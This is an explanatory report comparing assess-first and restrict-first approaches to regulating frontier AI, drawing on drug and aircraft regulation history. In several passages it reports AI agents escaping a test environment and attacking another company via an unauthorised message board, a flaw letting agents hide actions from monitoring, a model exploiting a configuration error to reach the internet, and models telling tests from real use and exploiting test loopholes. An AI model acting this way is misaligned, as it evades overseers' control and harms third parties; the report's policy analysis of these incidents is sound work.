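# Expert risk assessment bodies or immediate restrictions: how to begin regulating frontier AI

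## The two orders of regulation and why the choice has become urgent

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them with very large amounts of data and computing power. Lawmakers often use computing power to define which models a law covers. The models write software, answer expert questions in science and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision.

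A government can begin regulating frontier models in one of two orders. In the assess-first order, it creates an assessment body, an expert organisation that tests or reviews a technology's risks and records its findings, and later writes restrictions based on what that body learns. In the restrict-first order, it limits or halts development or release, and works out the detailed rules while the limit holds.

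Both orders have organised support in Washington. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Phil Aroneanu of the campaign group Irreplaceable argues that stopping all frontier development would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, represented in the article by Nat Purser, wants compulsory audits of every frontier developer, which would let development continue during the audits.

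### How the two orders differ

| | Assess-first | Restrict-first |
|---|---|---|
| Default while evidence is missing | Companies go on training and releasing models | The restricted activity stops |
| Who must prove what | Officials must show a danger before they intervene | Developers must show that the activity is safe enough to resume |
| Who decides in the meantime | Developers, with experts looking on | Legislators or ministers, often before experts have reported |
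| Route to reversal | A new rule, aimed at products already in use | An expiry date, a vote or a finding that lifts the limit |

The default is what the law permits while the evidence is still missing. It matters most at the start, when nobody can prove much. If experts cannot yet show whether a new kind of AI agent is safe or dangerous, the agent keeps running under assess-first but stays off under restrict-first. Whoever wants to change the default then carries the burden of proof.

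Who decides is partly a question of legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when the people bound by it have reason to accept it, because it is lawful and its makers were fair, competent and publicly accountable. Elected politicians can claim a mandate for a sudden halt that experts may lack, but they may not understand the technology as well as experts do. An assessment body without enough experts of its own may also delegate part of the checking to the regulated company's staff or private auditors. Relying heavily on the industry risks capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

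A halt is easier to reverse than the release of an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone may download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers cannot recall such a model once it is out. If a government assesses first and finds a danger in a model already released this way, the government cannot withdraw it. A government can lift a halt by order, though it cannot recover the lost months, and a halt with no end date gives its supporters little reason to hurry the assessment.

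### Testing, documentation, approval and halts

Public debate often conflates four tools that affect companies in quite different ways. Testing produces findings but does not by itself oblige anyone to act on them. In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

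Under a documentation duty, a company must write down, publish or file how it assesses and manages risks. Anthropic, for instance, wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier developers, and kept its own separate safety policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as a company filing one document for the law and working from another. He supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game.

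Approval regulation goes much further, with a standing rule that nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. A clear AI example is a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds, and any model that crosses one to be blocked from training or deployment unless its safety has improved to match.

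A halt, also called a pause or moratorium, is a temporary stop to development, use or release. In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. A government could require such a halt by law.

Approval regulation keeps a product off the market by default, which distinguishes it from assess-first even though an assessment comes before every sale. A country can arrive at approval regulation by either order. An assessment body can gather evidence for years until legislators give it a veto, or legislators can impose a halt and later replace it with case-by-case approval.

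### Two kinds of error and the evidence dilemma

A regulator judging a single model can err by allowing a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do, and *B* the benefit the public loses if the regulator blocks a safe model. Release has an expected loss of *pH*, and blocking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, so blocking is better whenever *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *B*/*H*. If the possible harm is a hundred times the benefit forgone, a one per cent chance of danger is about enough to justify blocking the model. If harm and benefit are equal, blocking is justified only when the model is more likely than not to be dangerous.

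The difficulty is in estimating the inputs. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for the next frontier model, and two people who differ a thousandfold over *H* will differ over policy even if they agree on every fact about present models. A short halt makes *B* smaller, because the public gets the benefit late instead of never, and this is a large part of the appeal of restrict-first. Delay still harms people, however. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived, and he expects AI to bring many more cures.

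Policymakers face another problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The capabilities of general-purpose AI grow quickly, they write, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. Their report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and draws on over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma does not favour either order of regulation.

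Legislators who act early could restrict the wrong thing. A commentary in Lawfare warns that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not capture future models. Legislators would then have to go through the whole legislative process again to correct the mistake.

A less obvious weakness of waiting is that the evidence may not come. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in real use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could escape notice. Developers also have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Time alone will not fix these problems. Someone needs access to the evidence and a reason to look for it, which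 is the best argument for founding an assessment body early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, similarly recommends that policymakers set up reporting arrangements through which frontier developers produce evidence.

Amodei thinks that a halt on training new models would have deprived researchers of evidence in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause, but that this objection is now out of date. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. If he is right, a halt would leave researchers plenty to study, but it would achieve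 nothing unless somebody did that research.

### Before and after a regulator exists

A government chooses between the two orders before any regulator exists. By contrast, an established regulator with emergency power, meaning legal authority to stop an activity at once and complete the full review afterwards, can reasonably allow activities by default. It already has the staff, files and inspectors to investigate a concern while the activity continues, and it can still stop the activity within days if the concern proves serious.

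A government starting from nothing has none of these. If it chooses assess-first and a danger appears in the first year, it may have a good report on the danger but no legal power to act on it. The speed of established agencies in past crises in other industries is therefore poor evidence of how quickly a new agency could act. What a government should do in its first year is also a separate question from what a mature regulator should do.

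The first law can also establish both expert assessment and powers to restrict AI. The Frontier Act, one of several bills before Congress, would combine licensed assessors with a power to suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The question of who may stop a frontier model at short notice became a practical one in June 2026, when an order took two Anthropic models offline.

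### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so the figure is already old. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His company sells these models, so he is not neutral, but he also says the speed worries him because AI now helps build the next generation of AI.

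In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be in separate enclosures had used an unauthorised message board. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same disposition and more ability could do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though this is one executive's estimate. The episode also doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining it. In February they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that.

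The inquiry after the attack is as relevant to regulation as the attack itself. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's own technical account. At OpenAI's request, outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the review published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had six days on the company's premises, and OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions they mark in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI still chose the investigators and the dates, whereas a public assessment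 body with a legal right of access could have set its own terms. Such a body might even have caught the warning signs, though that would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the tests.

So far, developers have paused training on their own initiative. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An 11-day halt followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised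 activity by its agents.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November 2026 to January 2027, and may delay it again if its safeguards are not ready by then. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require roughly 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei presents these steps as experiments and does not promise to make them permanent. They share a weakness with OpenAI's pauses, because the company that stops also decides how much evidence is enough to restart, and its competitors need not stop at all.

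In September, Amodei called for AI development to slow, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he wants compulsory testing and regulators with the power to block a model.

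President Trump has dismissed talk of AI destroying the world as a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress cannot rush AI legislation. The accord that Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed later that month is voluntary. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". Democrats take control of Congress in 2027. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

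## Medicines: approval before sale in the United States and Britain

People who want AI systems to need regulatory approval usually take medicines as their model. The United States and Britain both now require approval before a medicine is sold. In stages, each after a disaster, the United States gave an agency that already had inspectors the power to refuse approval. Britain began with a committee of doctors who had no legal powers. Neither country stopped the sale of new medicines while it worked out the law.

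### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, trace American drug regulation to a 1906 law that let federal officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove some of them, but not block new ones. The agency that enforced it became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's own history, *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, few people defended the old law by the 1930s, but Congress took five years to pass its replacement.

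*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what ended the delay. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported a demand for sulfanilamide in liquid form. Doctors had safely used the drug for some time, as tablets and powder, to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, and the company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require it, although medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could destroy the kidneys. The company sent out the first of 633 shipments in early September.

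On 11 October doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association about a number of deaths. The association's laboratory identified the poison, and the association put out warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard on 14 October, from a doctor in New York. By then Massengill had sent telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill, and the FDA made the company send stronger ones. Almost all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists went looking for the bottles. They read through 20,000 sales slips in one establishment and traced some 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities had jailed him. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had distributed, and those six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

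The FDA could seize the drug by charging the company with misbranding, because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it. As an established agency with trained staff, the FDA could act within days, but it had the legal power to do so only by accident.

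President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths came to light. Congress could move that fast because it already had a bill and, as Ballentine notes, had settled most of the arguments over it before anyone died. The Act required manufacturers to apply to the FDA, with evidence of safety, before selling a new drug.

### Thalidomide and the end of approval by silence

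Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not intervene within 60 days. This was a weakness, because an overworked reviewer could in effect approve a drug by doing nothing.

The most famous test of this rule came when the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already widely used abroad. FDA supervisors gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had reviewed only one before. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill and thought it suited their newest staff member. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market. In other countries, it caused birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

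Kelsey's refusal is often cited as proof that approval works, but it is only partial evidence. The law controlled sale, not trials, and around 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in trials that no regulator supervised. More testing would not necessarily have revealed the danger either. Wilson, in *Living with Drugs*, a column on medicine in The Spectator, thought it most unlikely that any control system of the time would have stopped thalidomide, because nobody was then thinking about drugs that damage a foetus. His point applies well to required tests, which can be designed only for harms that somebody has thought of. It applies less well to a veto, because a reviewer who finds the evidence thin can hold a product back without knowing what is wrong with it.

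Congress amended the Act in October 1962, again by passing a bill that was already pending. The amendments reversed the default, so that a drug now stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. The FDA had 180 days to decide, or whatever longer period its review required. Congress also added the words "and effectiveness" after "safety" in the definition of a new drug, so a manufacturer had to show its product worked. Manufacturers had to keep records of harmful reactions and report them promptly.

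Manufacturers had never had to prove that most of the drugs already on sale were effective. As the US Supreme Court (1973) explained, applying the amendments' new standard at once would have made nearly every drug that had entered the market since 1938 illegal unless experts generally recognised it as effective. Congress therefore gave existing drugs transitional protection, and the FDA carried out a long review of their effectiveness. Any country that introduces approval for AI models will have the same problem, since people will already depend on models that no regulator has examined.

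### Britain's committee without legal powers

Before thalidomide, a British company could put most new drugs on sale on its own responsibility. After the disaster, a government sub-committee recommended a voluntary system of expert review. Two of its members dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme inadequate and wanted a thorough reform of the law. Hansard (1963), the official report of Parliament, records the government's answer that legislation on such a large subject would take time and that drug safety should not wait for it.

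The resulting Committee on Safety of Drugs, an assessment body, began work at the start of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a professor of therapeutics. It judged whether a company had tested a drug's toxicity well enough to try it on patients, and later whether the trials justified general sale. It also collected reports of harm after drugs went on sale. Its members were mostly practising doctors who served part-time and unpaid, supported by a small professional staff. Companies had no legal duty to obey the committee, but the manufacturers had agreed to submit every new product and accept its verdict.

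The companies had good reasons to keep their word. Wilson points out that they knew the alternative was legislation, which they most wanted to avoid. They also risked bad publicity. In February 1965 an MP asked about ten drugs that the committee had rejected, and the Minister of Health, Kenneth Robinson, replied that the committee had no evidence that any had reached the market. He said that its files were confidential, but that the possibility of a public statement that a company had ignored its advice would be "a very powerful sanction" (Hansard, 1965). Formal rejections were rare because companies with weak evidence usually withdrew their applications first.

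The committee was also quick, taking under three months on average to decide whether a drug could go on sale. *Red taping drugs* (1970), a column in The Spectator, reported this figure and claimed that no country with comparably sophisticated controls was nearly as fast. When the committee's assessors disliked something in an application, they telephoned the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting. The column also claimed that the committee had made no important mistakes, but the columnist openly admired it, and a few years without a scandal cannot show how many harmful drugs it let through. If something had gone wrong, this informality could easily have looked like capture by the industry, because most of the assessors had at some time worked in it and outsiders could not read the files.

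Robinson and the committee nevertheless wanted a statute. In its annual report for 1965, the committee said that the lack of legal powers had not hampered it, but that the arrangements should have a permanent basis in law. When Robinson presented the bill that became the Medicines Act 1968, he told the Commons that it would have been "a less good Bill" without four years of the committee's experience, which had shown the need for flexibility (Hansard's *Medicines Bill*). This is the clearest support in the history of medicines for the assess-first order. The experts gathered practical knowledge before Parliament fixed the rules, and dangerous products did not go unchecked in the meantime. But that protection, unlike the knowledge, depended on every company treating the committee's advice as binding.

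The Act gave companies rights that they had lacked under the informal system. Ministers became the licensing authority, answerable to Parliament, and could not refuse a licence on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy without consulting an expert committee. An applicant facing refusal could put its case to that committee, then had 28 days to ask for a further hearing before a separate Medicines Commission, and was entitled to reasons. Products already on sale received "licences of right", which let officials bring them into the system gradually. The experts kept most of their influence. A minister told Parliament that, subject to appeals, the licensing authority had always acted on the committee's advice (Hansard, 1972).

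The effects of thalidomide became known in Britain in 1962, but the Act's provisions took effect only in 1971, the last year covered by Murphy Young's (2021) doctoral thesis on the medicines trade. The voluntary committee operated for most of those nine years.

### How a modern approval works

The US Code's *New drugs* (2016) now bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in force. A company first tests the drug on animals, and must then register it with the FDA as an investigational new drug before studying it in people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and efficacy in people who have the disease.

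The company and the FDA agree on which results, called end points, will count as success. For a cancer drug, the end point might be longer survival or a surrogate, such as a smaller tumour. Researchers can measure a surrogate sooner, but it matters to patients only if it predicts how they will fare. The company then submits a very large file of evidence, and the FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks.

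It does not require proof that the drug is harmless. Robinson gave the Commons two examples to explain why, and both still hold. A drug with serious side effects could deserve a licence if it treated an even more dangerous disease, and a very effective drug for a trivial complaint might be refused because its side effects were out of proportion.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation by the link between testing and the regulator's power to veto a product. A regulator that can only order tests has little power over a company that does them badly. If the company cannot sell the product until the regulator accepts the results, it has a strong reason to test well and to test more than it otherwise would. This incentive carries over to later products because new drugs tend to earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company needs the FDA's goodwill for its next application.

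This leverage weakens after approval. The FDA can order further studies, change a drug's label or take it off the market, and it collects reports of adverse events from doctors and companies, but by then the company is already earning revenue from the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had completed 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise finds that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply once a drug is on sale. This counts against any plan to release an AI model first and rely on the developer to finish the safety work later.

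The institute also warns about the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the FDA's reviews. The fees pay for enough reviewers, but the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies whose products it judges, and the institute thinks this gives them leverage. An AI regulator that needed to hire expensive specialists quickly would be tempted to adopt the same arrangement.

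### How much time approval costs

Critics of the FDA have long complained of a "drug lag", in which patients in the United States wait longer for useful medicines than patients elsewhere. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a post by opponents of AI licensing, gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker used for high blood pressure that reached Americans three years after Europeans. The post cites expert estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to beta blockers, and tens of thousands per decade from FDA delays in general.

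The argument behind these figures is sound. Officials get the blame when a drug they approved kills someone, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. A regulator that responds to blame will therefore be too cautious, though it is harder to say by how much. An estimate of lives lost to delay leaves out the people whom the same caution protected, such as the American children whose mothers never took thalidomide. Judging the whole system would require counting both, and the post doesn't estimate the lives saved.

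Out of Control, citing the US National Academies of Sciences, puts the time from a drug's discovery to its registration at 10 to 15 years. Most of that time goes to laboratory work and trials, some of which a responsible company would have done without any regulator. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days for its own decision, which could be extended. Carpenter and Ezell also say that the main cost of approval lies in the experiments beforehand, not in the agency's decision. Hiring more reviewers would therefore save only a little time. Larger savings would require weaker or faster tests, which is why surrogate end points are both useful and controversial.

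British experience suggests that procedure can add delay of its own. Hartley and Maynard (1982), using a survey from 1980, reported delays to clinical trials under the 1968 Act and discussed a return to a voluntary scheme like Dunlop's. We cannot attribute all of the added delay to the change from agreement to statute, because medicines and the tests for them also changed during the 1970s. By the time Hartley and Maynard published, the government had already cut the delays substantially, without giving up the veto, by exempting suitable trials from the certificate that the Act required. The government's own *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987) had "no doubt" that scrutiny before sale remained right. It objected only to delays longer than a thorough evaluation needed, because they kept useful medicines from patients and used up the short life of a patent.

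Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries long had weaker standards for medicines than the United States, then moved towards the American model, until many observers came to think Europe the stricter of the two. The pressure was towards stricter rules, contrary to the common fear that a strict country will lose its industry to a lax one. This may be partly because the United States was too large a market for companies to ignore. A country with fewer customers for AI could not count on the same result.

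### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. According to Out of Control, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, later said the Trump administration was considering holding back advanced models until they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon played this down.

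Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell are wary of comparing frontier AI with medicines. They list the conditions that make drug approval workable and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the law can define | A particular molecule or device | A model that others can retrain, extend or build into new systems |
| Known companies | Each application has a sponsor who answers for it | A few prominent developers, but many businesses that adapt or deploy their models |
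| Measurable risk | Familiar harms, large trials and established statistics | No settled indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Registered trials, with hospitals and outside scientists involved | Tests largely inside the company, with uneven records |
| Visible development | Hard to sell a new drug in secret | Large training runs need detectable amounts of computing power; smaller or foreign projects may escape notice |

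Defining the product is difficult for AI because an approval has to apply to something that stays the same. A drug licence covers a molecule, but a developer or customer can change what an AI model does after release by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by giving it software tools. If every change needed a new approval, the regulator would get more applications than it could handle, but if none did, the model in use might soon have little in common with the approved one. The FDA can also pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same substance, whereas reports about differently modified models are much harder to combine.

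Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and uncertainty about harm as the two greatest obstacles. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. For example, they know how often drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage and what happens to the patient. With AI, experts may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, helps only with dangers the testers think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a regulator should not impose the harshest restriction merely because someone can imagine the end of the world.

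This is a serious problem for approval, but it is hardly a reason to release the model. While nobody can measure the risk, whether the model is released depends on the default. Under the 1938 rule it would go on sale after 60 days, and under the 1962 rule it would stay off the market.

A misused AI model can also harm people who never used it, whereas a bad medicine mainly harms those who take it. A drug company can leave an abandoned medicine on a shelf, but a developer that decides not to release a dangerous model still has to stop others from stealing it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin earlier, before a large training run or the operation of a large data centre. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes this question more pressing, because the agents responsible were still being tested and a rule that applied only at sale would not have covered them.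 Medicines offer a precedent for earlier approval, since under the British Act a company needed a certificate before it tried a drug on patients, well before it needed a licence to sell it.

Enforcement would take many people. By Carpenter and Ezell's count, American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of indicators to them every quarter. Nobody collects comparable information about AI developers. Doctors and insurers also help to police medicines, since a drug they will not prescribe or pay for has few customers, but people can use a chatbot without a prescription.

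### Approving models or approving their uses

The AI Now Institute finds that FDA methods fit best at the level of the application, meaning a product with a definite purpose, though its report takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. A regulator can test whether a system that reads medical scans finds tumours, and what happens when it misses one, but it cannot test a general-purpose model this way because nobody can list the model's uses in advance. For general-purpose models, the institute suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and calls for at least a duty to document the model and its training data.

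That division makes sense for most everyday harms, such as a hiring tool that discriminates. It does much less about the dangers that lead people to propose licensing frontier models. Someone who uses a general model to plan a cyberattack has no product to submit for approval, and an agent that escapes from a developer's test environment is not yet a product. For these cases the regulator would have to examine the underlying model, even though that is awkward.

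The institute's lesson about efficacy is more widely useful. The institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on harm and has seldom asked companies to prove the benefits they claim. A regulator cannot weigh risk against benefit with evidence about only one of them. The FDA's demand for evidence also created new knowledge, because companies had to find out how well their drugs worked. Compulsory testing of AI could have the same effect even if the first tests were poor.

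### Whether delay costs more in AI

Opponents of an "FDA for AI" say that delaying models would do far more damage than delaying medicines. A late drug harms patients with one disease, but Out of Control argues that a late model could slow progress across the whole economy, including the search for new drugs. Models also go out of date quickly, often within 10 to 15 months. On that estimate, a review as fast as the Dunlop committee's would take up to about a third of a model's useful life, and a 180-day review could take more than half. The post adds that large companies can afford the paperwork while start-ups and universities cannot, and that requiring a licence for software that produces speech may be unconstitutional.

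If every new model waited six months, the public would always be using technology six months older than it might have had, and people who needed the better model would lose out. But the loss would be smaller than this arithmetic implies, because the previous models would still be available. Because AI can be used in every industry, it can do harm as widely as it does good, so the scale of its benefits does not by itself favour quick release.

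The opponents have a stronger argument when they ask what "proven safe" would mean. The FDA never demands such proof, and its reviewers can weigh benefit against risk because each application is for a particular disease. A frontier model has no such defined use, so a regulator told to establish its safety in general could keep asking for evidence indefinitely. A workable rule would have to specify particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and the test results that would be enough for release.

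Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They think the conditions for it may not exist yet, but that registration, reporting and better testing could help create them. Drug regulation developed in this way, with powers to inspect and remove products in 1906, a limited veto in 1938 and a full one in 1962, while pharmacology and statistics improved. They also see a weakness in going step by step. American drug law advanced because disasters exposed its gaps, and the country was still able to correct its mistakes afterwards. That might not be possible after the worst harms from AI, so Carpenter and Ezell allow that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

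## Aviation: certification, delegation and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers, like drug companies, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product. The regulator can also ground every aircraft of a type at once. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had this emergency power when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018. The FAA also had trained staff and an internal estimate of how many more crashes to expect. But it let the 737 MAX keep flying, and a second one crashed less than five months later.

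### Research before licences

The United States founded an aviation research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), before it licensed pilots. NACA, a forerunner of NASA, could study aircraft but had no power to forbid flights. The Air Commerce Act introduced federal licensing of pilots and aircraft in the 1920s. In the 1950s, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

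This apparent example of assessing first is weak evidence for that order. NACA's main purpose was to help American engineers build better aircraft, and assessing the risks to passengers was at most a by-product. In addition, an early aircraft could kill only the few people in it or beneath it, so the country could tolerate learning from accidents.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a licensing system for frontier AI modeled on type certification, the FAA's process for approving aircraft designs. A manufacturer brings a design to the FAA, and the two agree on a certification basis, which lists every requirement the aircraft must meet. Most of these come from the federal code, which contains thousands of very specific requirements for large airliners. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.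 If a design has a feature that the code does not cover, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32.

The manufacturer then writes a certification plan. For each requirement, the plan gives a means of compliance, meaning the test or calculation that will prove the aircraft meets it. The FAA publishes guidance on means of compliance for common requirements. To "show" compliance, in the FAA's terms, the manufacturer tests the aircraft under heavy loads and extreme conditions on the ground and flies it for thousands of hours. To "find" compliance, FAA staff check the results and repeat a sample of the tests, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft.

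If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. A separate production certificate covers the factory, which could build a good design badly. Once the aircraft is in service, the FAA can issue airworthiness directives, which require operators to correct an unsafe condition, for instance by inspecting a part or changing a procedure.

Manufacturers can avoid much of this work by modifying an aircraft that already has a certificate. The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an airliner first certified in 1967, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate.

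### Why a separate body investigates accidents

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. The FAA does not lead the investigation because its own approval of the aircraft may have contributed to the crash, and most agencies would be reluctant to blame themselves.

The board investigated battery fires on an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner, and reported in November 2014. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the board found inadequate testing, flawed technical assumptions and lax oversight by the FAA. The committee found similar failings in the certification of the MAX, which the FAA approved more than two years after the board's report. The board's independence had allowed it to be frank about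 the failings it found, but nobody had to act on its findings.

AI has no equivalent of the board, so OpenAI could choose its own investigators after the attack on Hugging Face.

### From the first crash to the second

The House committee's report is the fullest account of what happened to the MAX. Democratic staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records during an 18-month inquiry. They wanted to change the law, and their tone is often harsh, but the main facts come from Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

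The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some critical situations. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could put an aircraft that was flying normally into a dive.

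On 28 October 2018, MCAS began pushing the nose down on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, just after a mechanic had replaced the sensor it relied on. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew which switches would cut power to the controls MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew, who did not have that information, took off in the same aircraft with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

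Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots how to respond to this kind of failure. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, told the committee in writing that the agency had already decided that Boeing would have to change the design. The agency still had to decide whether the MAX could keep flying until Boeing had done so.

In an analysis dated 3 December, FAA staff used a standard method to estimate the accident risk. They assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly if MCAS misfired, and still predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if nobody fixed the software. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

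The committee calls this gambling with the public's safety. But the estimate of 15 crashes is less damning than it looks, because it covers 30 years and a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If those crashes were spread evenly, there would be one for every 9,600 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year). The real fleet had fewer than 400 aircraft and would have flown for about 250 aircraft-years before the fix, so on the FAA's assumptions the chance of another crash in that time was only a few per cent.

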